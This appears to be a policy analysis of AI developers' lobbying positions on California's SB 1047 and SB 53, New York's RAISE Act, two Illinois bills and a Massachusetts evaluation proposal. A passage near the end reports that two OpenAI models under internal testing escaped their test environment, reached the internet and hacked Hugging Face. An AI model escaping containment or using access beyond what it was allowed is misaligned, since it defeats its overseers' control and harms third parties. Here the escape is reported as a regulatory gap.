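Anthropic had more visible influence on the final text than any other developer. In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it did not support the bill as it stood, would support it if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed, and "may or may not" support it if the legislature made only some. The committee passed an amended version in mid-August. Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final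 vote*).

| What Anthropic asked for in July | The bill as passed |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, a planned state agency that would issue guidance and accredit auditors | Abolished, but another agency received some of its powers |
| End most penalties for weak precautions when no harm has occurred | Penalties only after harm or under an imminent threat; court orders still possible earlier |
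| Make the quality of a company's protocol a factor in judging whether it took reasonable care | Added |
| Remove references to perjury | Removed |
| Remove rules on uniform pricing of computing power and models | Removed |
| Remove customer checks by operators of large computing clusters | Kept |
| Allow 15 days to report an incident | Deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| Protect only direct employees as whistleblowers, and only over false statements or breaches of the protocol | Protection still covered contractors and wider concerns |

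The change to penalties mattered most. Under the July text, the state could have sought large penalties from a company whose tests did not give "reasonable assurance" against a catastrophe, even if nothing had gone wrong. The final version required "reasonable care", a standard courts already use in negligence cases, and mostly limited the penalties to cases where someone had been hurt. Anthropic argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked and that a state agency could easily require the wrong ones. It admitted that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety framework the first time it applied the framework to a product.

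That is a reasonable argument about a young field, but the amendment made the bill weaker at preventing harm, since a company with a poor protocol would usually face no fine until the harm had happened or was imminent. Anthropic also wrote in the letter that it did not believe the private sector had "adequate incentives to manage these risks effectively", one of the frankest statements by any lab about overseeing itself.

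### What the developers wrote

OpenAI and Anthropic both sent letters about the amended bill on 21 August and reached different conclusions.

OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener from its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (OpenAI (2024)). Kwon wrote that the federal government should regulate frontier models because of their importance to national security and competitiveness. He argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation and that states would compete with federal agencies for the few people who understand the risks. He also warned that the bill would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. He did not discuss the previous week's amendments or argue that OpenAI would find the duties hard to meet.

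Amodei wrote to Newsom for Anthropic that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that "we are not certain of this". Anthropic (2024) thought companies like itself could manage the compliance burden. It particularly valued the requirement to be honest about safety protocols, because nothing then stopped a company from making misleading statements about its protocol or its test results. It still disliked the attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm had occurred, and it found the rules for auditors ambiguous. The letter set out pros and cons to inform the governor's decision but did not ask him to sign.

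Cost is a poor explanation for OpenAI's opposition, since Anthropic was much smaller and thought it could comply. Kwon's stated objection was that a state should not be the enforcer, which no amendment to a California bill could have resolved.

Meta had written in June, before the main amendments. Rob Sherman, its deputy chief privacy officer, argued that the bill "fundamentally misunderstands" AI and would make developers liable for scenarios they were not equipped to prevent, according to *Big Tech and the little guy* (2024). The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* quotes him objecting to "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers". Meta released its Llama models openly, so the duties he objected to would have affected its own business.

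Google claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Its formal position was milder than OpenAI's. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reported that a committee analysis listed Google as opposed unless amended, Meta as having "concerns" and IBM as fully opposed.

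Meta, Google and Microsoft sent long letters, but The Markup found that the companies said little about protecting whistleblowers. Anthropic, by contrast, asked for narrower whistleblower protections because it feared that vague complaints could leak its intellectual property. That request deserves more criticism than it got, because when a lab manages its own risks, its employees may be the only people who know that something has gone wrong.

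Elon Musk of xAI, the exception among the heads of the large developers, wrote on X on 26 August that it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill. This was consistent with his long-standing calls for AI regulation, and the bill could have applied to his own company. But he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may not have minded a law that burdened it, and posting on X took little effort.

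### Trade associations and investors

Trade groups began opposing the bill months before the labs sent their letters. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March, arguing that the issue was "appropriately being addressed at the federal level" (CalChamber, 2024). It used the same words in an 8 May letter to another committee, published by the software industry association SIIA (2024). OpenAI's main argument in August was therefore one the coalition had been making since March.

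The August amendments did not change the coalition's position. CalChamber's *Floor Alert* (2024) told Assembly members that the bill was "fundamentally flawed, and no amount of fine-tuning" could fix it. It added that many coalition members had signed the White House voluntary commitments. Only 16 companies had signed, so some of these companies must have belonged to the groups behind the alert. The coalition was citing the commitments as a reason to reject a law, although the White House had presented them as a stopgap until binding rules arrived.

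Other groups disputed that there was any danger. In a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto, NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers called the bill's critical harms "theoretical" and cited research that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity". Chamber of Progress, another technology trade group, also signed the letter (R Street Institute, *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*). No frontier lab made that argument in its own name. Anthropic thought serious misuse could be one to three years away, and OpenAI, in its letter, treated biological and nuclear risks as matters of national security.

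According to Transformer, every major AI developer was either lobbying against the bill directly or belonged to a group that was, such as Chamber of Progress. A company could discuss the danger seriously in its own letter while its dues helped pay for a campaign that dismissed the danger, though membership alone doesn't prove that the company wanted the campaign.

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website, stopsb1047.com, with a form letter for voters to send to their representatives. Y Combinator, which funds and trains startups, organized a letter against the bill from more than 130 founders. Both investors presented themselves as defenders of small companies against a plot by the market leaders, although both owned stakes in OpenAI, Transformer reported. Andreessen Horowitz itself wrote to Wiener on 2 August that "nearly every major developer and investor" had concerns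 about the bill, which also fits poorly with the claim of a plot (Andreessen Horowitz (2024)).

The founders' letter claimed that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. Wiener called this categorically false. The earlier text made it perjury to lie to the state about a model's design or testing, not to fail to foresee misuse. Andreessen Horowitz put the worry more carefully, arguing that officers would have to swear to uncertain judgments about risk and could be prosecuted if they left something out. The bill contained no perjury clause after August.

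### Current and former employees

Some employees at Meta, OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and signed a letter supporting the bill, according to Improve the News' *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*. A current employee's signature carries some weight because signing risks antagonizing their employer, though the signatories were not a random sample of staff.

On 23 August 2024, two former OpenAI employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in their *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* that they had resigned because they no longer trusted OpenAI to develop its systems safely, honestly and responsibly. They were "disappointed but not surprised" by its opposition to the bill. They alleged that GPT-4 had gone to users in India in violation of OpenAI's own safety procedures, and that OpenAI had told departing staff to give up the right to criticize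 it or risk losing equity worth millions of dollars.

Kokotajlo told The Markup that Microsoft's 2022 release in India, to a few thousand users and without approval, was the kind of event the bill would have prevented or led someone to report. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to raise issues and that it had dropped the nondisparagement terms.

Saunders and Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in protest and were not neutral. But their allegations concern how OpenAI handled its own safety rules, so they are more direct evidence about whether it can be trusted with catastrophic risk than its position on a bill. The two treated Anthropic differently, disagreeing with some of its amendments but crediting it with raising specific concerns and then accepting a bill that addressed only some of them.

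### Testing the objections against the text

Kwon was right that federal agencies know more about biological and nuclear weapons than a state attorney general does. If California had sued a developer over inadequate tests, its lawyers would have needed that expertise. The bill partly addressed this gap. Developers had to consider guidance from the federal AI Safety Institute, their duties did not apply where they strictly conflicted with a federal contract, and none of the chapter applied where federal law preempted it. Kwon's objection is strongest if Congress is about to act. Anthropic agreed that the federal government might in theory be the best place to regulate, but feared that Congress would not act in time. The candidate for a federal law, the FRONTIER Act, reached the House almost two years after Kwon's letter.

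OpenAI asked for federal regulation in place of SB 1047, but none of the federal bills it said it supported would have required developers to do anything, as Kwon described them. One gave congressional backing to the AI Safety Institute, another widened access to AI research resources, and a third funded or promoted AI education.

People outside the AI labs held the same view, so the fact that OpenAI held it is weaker evidence about the company. Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August to object to the bill (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). On 19 August she and colleagues acknowledged that the amendments had improved it but still saw "substantial problems with the underlying construct" (House Science Committee Democrats (2024)). Lofgren represents part of Silicon Valley, so she was not disinterested either.

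Wiener responded to the concern that companies would leave California by saying that moving would achieve nothing, since the bill covered any company doing business in the state. The bill's text doesn't quite support him, because it defined a developer as anyone who trains a covered model, without mentioning California. Andreessen Horowitz had noticed this omission and argued that a developer could escape the bill by moving out of the state, because courts presume that state laws don't apply beyond state borders. A court would have had to settle the question, and the omission also made a constitutional challenge more likely.

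Still, there was little evidence for the prediction that companies would leave California. Wiener recalled that technology companies had said the same about California's 2018 privacy law and then stayed. Saunders and Kokotajlo said that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act. Companies are more likely to withhold a product than to relocate, and Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that Apple and Meta had recently held back AI products from the EU. Because of the veto, nobody found out what companies would have done in California.

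The objection that the bill's duties were vague has some merit even for the final text. "Reasonable care" is a familiar legal standard, but nobody had applied it to training an AI model, and the clause on other harms of comparable severity was open-ended. Anthropic asked the legislature to delete that clause, but it stayed. The bill did list what a court should consider, including how good the developer's protocol was, whether the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies.

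Meta objected that the standards did not exist yet, and Anthropic objected to a state agency writing them. But if neither the legislature nor an agency specifies the precautions, the law has to use general terms and leave the details to the companies. SB 1047 mostly did that, which made it vague but flexible.

Claims that the bill would cover ordinary startups were less convincing. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the $100 million threshold meant little because many AI startups had raised more than that. But the threshold applied to the computing cost of training a single model, and a startup that raises $100 million also has other expenses. The firm was right that the earlier text covered some fine-tuning regardless of cost, and the August version added the $10 million minimum.

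Of all the objections, the claim that the bill would harm open models had the firmest basis in its text. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, and two organizations that support open AI development shared Meta's concern and raised it on 8 August (Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024)). Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* worried that liability would deter companies from releasing model weights, which many startups rely on because they can't afford to train a model from scratch.

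Andreessen Horowitz had interpreted the July version as requiring developers to be able to shut down models outside their control, which is impossible once anyone can download the weights. The version that passed limited the shutdown duty to models the developer controlled, but it still required developers to take reasonable care that modified copies of their models did not cause critical harm. A company that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and withdraw the model, while one that has published the weights can do neither, so this duty would have been much harder for Meta to meet than for OpenAI.

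Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous the model is. If someone could cheaply turn an open model into a tool for making biological weapons, the bill should have discouraged its release. For models without such capabilities, the bill would have banned nothing, though legal uncertainty might still have made developers overly cautious.

### Did the bill only ask for what labs had promised?

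Wiener answered OpenAI the same day in *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, 2024). He said the company's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision of the bill" and that SB 1047 asked large labs to do "what they've already committed to doing", which was to test their models for catastrophic risk. The first remark is slightly unfair, because Kwon objected to enforcement by the attorney general and a new state board. The second is true of the safety work, most of which OpenAI, Google and Meta had already promised in their White House and Seoul commitments.

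Unlike those promises, the bill would have let the state sue, required an annual audit, set a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and protected employees who went to the attorney general. It would also have taken the final judgment about risk away from the companies, because a court could have found a risk unreasonable even if the developer thought it acceptable.

A trustworthy lab could therefore have opposed SB 1047 because it feared a hostile attorney general or a jury that didn't understand the technology. But those are objections to particular clauses, and OpenAI's letter contained almost none of that kind. Anthropic and Meta did address particular clauses, so it is easier to believe that their disagreement was honest, even though Meta's position also matched its commercial interest.

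Wiener also made an argument that didn't depend on distrusting anyone. According to The Markup, he told legislative hearings that nobody knew "who will run these companies in a year or five years", or what profit pressures they would face. A promise by today's executives would not necessarily bind their successors.

### The veto

The bill passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) gave two main reasons. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security" when smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, so strict standards would apply to "even the most basic functions"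 of a large model.

The first reason identifies a real weakness in thresholds based on computing power, but it supports regulating more models, which few of the bill's opponents wanted. The second makes more sense for risks like biased hiring decisions than for the ones in this bill, because a model that can help someone build a biological weapon is dangerous regardless of the setting its developer intended it for.

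Newsom also rejected OpenAI's central argument. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act, and disagreed with those who said the state had no role in risks to national security. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he wanted rules with a better empirical basis and that, on the day of the veto, he announced he had enlisted leaders in the field to help the state. His veto message mentioned the harm to innovation and California's many leading AI companies, so industry pressure may have influenced him, but the message doesn't establish that any lab's letter changed his mind.

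### What the letters left out

A public letter records a company's stated position on a particular version of the bill at a particular date, and later readers can check its claims. It shows much less about how hard the company lobbied, what it told legislators in private, or whether its stated reason was the one that decided its position. Amodei described some of this hidden activity in December 2026, in a post on X answering a critic of Anthropic's record. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduced the post in Chinese translation.

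By his account, Anthropic concluded early on that all the large AI companies detested the bill, and that Newsom would almost certainly veto it unless at least one of them became neutral or supportive. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. For weeks he spent several hours a day on the bill, talking to the other companies about their concerns, reading skeptics such as Dean Ball, drafting several alternative versions of the bill and writing most of the letter proposing amendments.

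Anthropic then tried to persuade the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the companies decided even the amended bill was too strict, and Anthropic was unwilling to weaken it further. He says he called Newsom to repeat Anthropic's cautious support. He also says an investor he does not name made "mafia-style" threats to get Anthropic to oppose the bill outright.

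This makes Anthropic's July letter look better than it did at the time. A lab that asks for weaker penalties may be trying to weaken a law it will have to obey, or to save a law that would otherwise fail. Anthropic's conduct in August fits the second explanation better, because it judged the bill worthwhile even though several clauses it disliked remained. But Amodei was defending his own company two years later, and only the letters can be checked independently. The letter to Newsom was also more hesitant than one would expect from a company that badly wanted his signature.

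Amodei blames some of the later hostility to AI regulation on the bill's advocates. He argues that they unintentionally helped build a lasting coalition against regulation by pushing too strong a bill and turning it into a fight between camps on social media. In his August 2024 letter, he had already faulted the bill's proponents for underrating the danger of burdensome rules until very late.

The record from 2024 only partly supports Amodei. The early drafts contained provisions that alarmed people outside the large labs, such as the perjury clause and the unclear shutdown duty. But the trade coalition opposed the bill from March, arguing that states should leave the matter to the federal government, and continued to oppose it after Wiener had removed many of the harshest provisions. A milder first draft would not have answered that objection. Amodei's own account also suggests that softening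 the bill was not enough, because the companies he lobbied refused a version that Anthropic had helped to soften. He did not name them or say which remaining provisions they could not accept.

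## Positions on state transparency and audit laws since 2025

After the veto of SB 1047, state legislators mostly shifted from trying to make labs liable for catastrophes to trying to make them publish their safety practices. Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed the shift partly to the controversy over that bill. It named California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Michigan's AI Transparency Act as the most significant successors, all of which would require major developers to publish documents on how they manage severe risks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found "signs of an emerging consensus" among state bills, including later ones in Illinois and Massachusetts, that developers should publish and implement safety frameworks.

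The newer laws mainly require a company to follow rules it wrote itself, which most of the large labs had promised to do at Seoul in 2024. A careful lab could have opposed SB 1047 because it feared a hostile attorney general or a confused jury, but those fears are weaker reasons to oppose the newer laws. Opposition to these laws is therefore stronger evidence about whether to trust a lab than opposition to SB 1047 was, though support for them is weaker evidence because they require less of the lab.

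### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. Scott Wiener wrote both bills. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

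The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

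A large developer has to:

- publish a safety framework covering its capability thresholds, tests, safeguards, security for unreleased weights and handling of risks from internal use, and then follow it
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk and the part outside evaluators played
- regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use
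- report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it protects employees who work on these risks and report a danger. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. Since only companies with over $500 million in revenue count as large, the maximum fine per violation is less than 0.2% of a large company's annual revenue.

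SB 53 leaves out much of SB 1047. It doesn't forbid releasing a dangerous model or require the ability to shut one down. The legislature also removed a requirement for outside audits, which would only have begun in 2030. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline is the one Anthropic asked for in 2024, when Wiener kept the deadline in SB 1047 at 72 hours.

OpenAI is a useful case to compare with the law because it had made most of the relevant promises but did not endorse the bill while it was pending.

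| SB 53 duty | What OpenAI had already promised or published | What the law added |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | Promised at Seoul in 2024; first framework published in 2023 | Fines for not following it |
| Report on each new frontier model | Promised at the White House in 2023 to publish major models' capabilities and limits | A ban on materially misleading statements |
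| Describe how it secures unreleased weights | Promised at the White House to guard them | A public description |
| Summarize risks from internal use for the state | Promised at Seoul to keep models in development below its own risk thresholds | Regular reports to a state office |
| Report critical incidents within 15 days | Promised at the White House to share information about risks | A deadline and an official recipient |
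| Protect staff who report dangers | Stated in 2024 that its policies protected their right to raise issues | Legal protection against retaliation |

OpenAI had already promised to do nearly all the safety work in the table. The additions are mostly reporting to the state and a fairly small fine for broken promises. A company could still object, for instance because a summary of its most dangerous internal models might leak from a state office, but that objection is much narrower than the ones raised against SB 1047.

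In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning behind California's SB 53. Lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act too early and leave the public exposed if they wait, so the law makes companies produce evidence that can inform later rules. Companies design and disclose their own practices, and public bodies check their claims. So far the arrangement relies more on trust than on verification, and Singer and colleagues think California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models.

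Mandated transparency has support among people who usually distrust regulation. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. This makes it harder for a lab to present its opposition to SB 53 as free-market principle.

### Who supported SB 53 and when

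Anthropic endorsed the bill on 8 September 2025, a few days before the legislature's final votes. Anthropic (2025) wrote that it preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones, but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". It said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047, and asked that regulators be able to update the rules as the technology changed. AiNews quoted Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark calling the bill "a solid blueprint for AI governance that cannot be ignored".

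OpenAI had taken a different approach a month earlier, in August. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom about state AI rules without naming SB 53. He recommended that California treat a developer as compliant if it signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. OpenAI's stated aim, as quoted by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, was to "avoid duplication and inconsistencies" between state requirements and the frameworks of the federal government and its allies. OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and already had an agreement with CAISI, so it could expect to qualify either way.

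The request was partly reasonable. A company that follows the European code does much of the work SB 53 requires, and governments often recognize each other's rules so that firms don't have to do the same work twice. The final law includes a narrow version of the idea, under which a developer may meet the incident-reporting duty through a federal standard that the state has found equivalent or stricter.

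But the letter asked for far more than that, and it soon drew an annotated rebuttal. A company could sign the European code without obeying it, and California would have had no way to check or enforce compliance. The code also requires companies to publish safety documents only where necessary, while SB 53 always requires it. The CAISI route was weaker still, because OpenAI could leave its agreement with CAISI, and CAISI had no power to punish anyone. Lehane's proposal would have let this voluntary agreement satisfy a binding law. He also urged California to spare small developers and startups, which the bill's thresholds already did. According to AiNews, Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, sharply criticized Lehane's stance.

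Sources disagree on how to classify the letter. The Future of Life Institute recorded "no public stance" on SB 53 for OpenAI, while *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) called it a law OpenAI "once fought". OpenAI never publicly asked Newsom to veto SB 53, but it asked for a way to avoid most of its requirements. Because the law was so close to OpenAI's own promises, this request counts against the company more than its outright opposition to SB 1047 does.

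Google left the public argument over SB 53 to others. According to the Future of Life Institute, TechNet, a trade association that represents Google, opposed the bill because of its broad scope and argued that its disclosures could expose trade secrets or worsen security weaknesses. The final text lets companies redact published documents to protect trade secrets and security, so the objection to disclosure is weak against it. TechNet's opposition is also only weak evidence of Google's own views, since it is an association's position.

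The Future of Life Institute found no public stance on SB 53 from Meta or xAI, although Meta did comment after the legislature had passed the bill, calling it a step in the right direction with areas for improvement. That comment could hardly affect the vote, and it committed Meta to nothing. Andreessen Horowitz was more openly hostile. Two of its executives warned that state AI bills could violate the Constitution by restricting interstate commerce, AiNews reported.

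### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act in June 2025, before California's SB 53 reached its final form. The version it passed was stricter than SB 53. It would have barred a large developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

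According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta opposed the bill through Tech:NYC, the AI Alliance and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. A group with ties to Google argued that the bill was too broad and could conflict with federal policy. Anthropic did not endorse the bill, and Clark criticized it publicly that summer. Anthropic's record of backing state safety laws is therefore less consistent than its later statements might suggest.

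Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amendments brought it close to SB 53. They removed the ban on releasing dangerous models, changed the coverage test to annual revenue above $500 million, and lowered the maximum fine to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, much shorter than California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

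The June version of the act took the final judgment about a model's safety away from the lab, as SB 1047 would have. Opposing it is therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than opposing a transparency law would be. The amended act is a fairer test of good faith, and OpenAI supported it by June 2026. By then, OpenAI's president was also helping to fund a super PAC that campaigned against the act's sponsor.

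### Two bills in Illinois

In 2026 OpenAI supported two Illinois bills that pointed in nearly opposite directions, one limiting developers' liability and the other adding outside audits.

State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the first, SB 3444, on 4 February, according to PPC Land. The bill would shield frontier developers from liability for causing the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) noted that the protection extended to cases where AI enabled someone to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report.

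OpenAI publicly backed SB 3444 in April. Anthropic announced its opposition the same month, as WIRED first reported. Cesar Fernandez, Anthropic's head of state and local government relations, told Fortune that transparency legislation should not "provide a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Protection from lawsuits in exchange for meeting a safety standard is a common bargain, and Dean Ball proposes one for AI. Under his proposal, private bodies would set standards and check that developers met them. SB 3444 required much less, since OpenAI was already publishing the kind of documents it called for. Under existing law, someone harmed by a company's carelessness can ordinarily sue even if the company was not reckless, and the bill would have removed that check. Many careful firms would oppose strict liability, as in the earlier numerical example, but fewer would ask to be exempt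 from liability for their own negligence. OpenAI's support for this bill therefore looks worse for the company than its opposition to SB 1047 did.

The liability shield would have applied from $1 billion in damage, an amount that a company of OpenAI's size could pay and would want to avoid paying. The threat of lawsuits could therefore deter harms of that size, even if it may not deter the worst catastrophes.

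The second bill, SB 315, became law in July 2026. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. OpenAI backed the bill before the governor signed it. Its public policy agenda of 3 June listed SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act as frameworks it supported, and OpenAI (2026) praised the laws' "enforceable accountability". By then, Anthropic was arguing for requirements that went beyond transparency.

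Ryan (2026) explains in the Bloomberg story *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* that the Illinois audits mainly check whether labs follow their own safety guidelines and make the disclosures the law requires. An auditor could confirm that a lab had followed its framework without assessing whether the framework was any good. The audits still go beyond SB 53, because an outsider would check whether the company's account of itself was true.

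### "Reverse federalism" and Anthropic's alternative

In the approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", states pass closely matching laws, these become a national standard in practice, and Congress eventually writes that standard into federal law. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, wrote that state laws should all provide for published safety frameworks and risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits.

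Lehane argued that states should keep to that list because a patchwork of laws would be hard for regulators to enforce and would divert developers' resources from safety work. He warned against asking states to "conduct highly technical reviews" because, he said, they lack the classified information and technical staff to judge national security risks. He also argued that a common standard at home would help the United States lead an international one. He accepted that legislators often add provisions to win votes, but he wanted states to stick to the essentials and avoid "policy creep".

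Some of this is sensible, since four states with four definitions of a reportable incident would produce a lot of paperwork and possibly no extra safety. But Lehane's claim that a patchwork would especially hurt startups is hard to reconcile with laws whose main duties start at $500 million in revenue. Convergence also matters a good deal to OpenAI, whose June agenda supports preempting state laws on the same risks once a comprehensive federal framework exists. If Congress copied the rules the states have agreed on, that preemption would keep states from going further.

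Outside observers have been more critical of the strategy. Gizmodo, drawing on a Politico report, described AI companies as doing everything in their power "to work the refs", with OpenAI lobbying first in California and New York and then in Illinois. In September 2026, Curi (2026), in *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds*, reported that the company was enlarging its policy team as efforts to regulate AI intensified across the country. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, notes that super PACs backed by OpenAI's president were spending heavily on a federal framework that would override state rules. Stan concludes that OpenAI's positions no longer look contradictory if it aims to control what the rules say, whichever legislature writes them.

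Anthropic has instead tried to make each new state law stronger than the last. In June 2026, its *Policy on the AI Exponential* noted that the company had supported state laws requiring companies to publish their safety practices, but argued that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" because AI was advancing so fast. In July, Fernandez told WIRED that the transparency bills of 2025 were "a really important start" but that policy had to keep up with the technology. Anthropic would accept preemption only if the federal law were at least as strong as its own proposed framework, and it wanted any preemption read narrowly (Anthropic, 2026). The framework adds that obeying federal rules should not by itself give a company immunity or a safe harbor under state law, which is consistent with Anthropic's opposition to SB 3444 two months earlier.

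Anthropic's approach also has drawbacks. A series of ever stricter state laws is likely to produce a patchwork, and in 2025 the company itself preferred a federal law to that. A state that moves quickly also has little evidence about how earlier laws worked, since New York's and Illinois's don't take effect until 2027. But waiting for evidence from disclosure laws makes most sense if the disclosures reveal the dangers in time, and by the summer of 2026 there was a good reason to doubt that they would.

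In late July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face. Constantin, drawing on Politico, reports that the event fell outside the disclosure and enforcement rules in California's law, SB 53. The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury, and a theft of data usually causes neither. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but only where this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI disclosed the breach itself, but a less forthcoming lab could apparently have kept it secret.

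### The Massachusetts proposal

The two strategies came into conflict in Massachusetts. On 24 July 2026, the state Senate passed an economic development bill with a section on frontier AI sponsored by Senator Barry Finegold. According to Ryan, the section would require leading labs to get independent reviews of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, which no state had required before. The evaluators would look for the potential to kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. Their findings would be public, but the state could not use them to stop AI development.

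The Massachusetts proposal also includes an annual compliance review like the one in Illinois. It differs in having evaluators judge a model's dangers independently of the developer's own guidelines. If a lab's thresholds were too lax, an Illinois auditor might find nothing wrong, but a Massachusetts evaluator could still tell the public that the model was dangerous.

Anthropic and safety groups supported the AI section of a Massachusetts bill, and OpenAI and Google opposed it, according to *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, PYMNTS's summary of The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Google took its position as a company, not only through an association. Fernandez called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country".

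Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency between states "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion", and he preferred that states follow Illinois. He compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking apart and rebuilding the engine every few months. He warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks lawmakers feared.

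The last point deserves the most attention, because delaying better tools for defenders does real harm if attackers are about to get powerful hacking tools. But the findings could not stop a model's release, so any delay would come from the evaluation itself, and lawmakers could reduce it by allowing release during the review. Lehane's argument that states lack the expertise also only partly applies, because independent evaluators would do the technical work. They might still lack classified information about weapons, which is a decent reason to want federal involvement. Checks limited to minor problems would not detect a catastrophic risk.

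Fowler's preference for Illinois has a subtler problem. OpenAI wants mandatory testing at the federal level, so it can't think that outside tests of dangerous models are useless or impossibly burdensome. It objects to a state requiring them. That objection would be more convincing if a federal requirement were close. Without one, its practical effect is to leave outside testing optional.

It is uncertain whether the section will become law. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the House passed its version of the economic bill 148 to 2 without any frontier AI provisions, and that a committee from both chambers has been negotiating since 30 July. The committee had not reached an agreement by 3 December, and the bill will die if it is not finished before the session ends on 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey did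 not include the AI rules in her original proposal either, and she has been trying to attract AI companies to the state.

### Whether OpenAI changed its mind

OpenAI now presents itself as a supporter of nearly all these laws. Lehane (2026) wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* on 9 September 2026 that the company had supported SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315 and "independent audits" in the Massachusetts legislation. The Massachusetts claim is carefully worded to cover the annual audits but not the evaluations every 120 days. The SB 53 claim omits the letter of August 2025. Gizmodo's statement that OpenAI "ultimately endorsed" SB 53 is more accurate.

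| Date | OpenAI's position | Where the law stood |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Asks that other agreements count as compliance with state rules | SB 53 still in the legislature |
| April 2026 | Backs the liability shield in SB 3444 | Pending in Illinois |
| 3 June 2026 | Supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 | First two enacted, SB 315 not yet signed |
| August 2026 | Opposes evaluations every 120 days | Passed only by the Massachusetts Senate |
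| 21 August 2026 | Asks California to extend SB 53 to models in training | SB 53 already in force |
| 9 September 2026 | Endorses four more California bills | All four already through the legislature |

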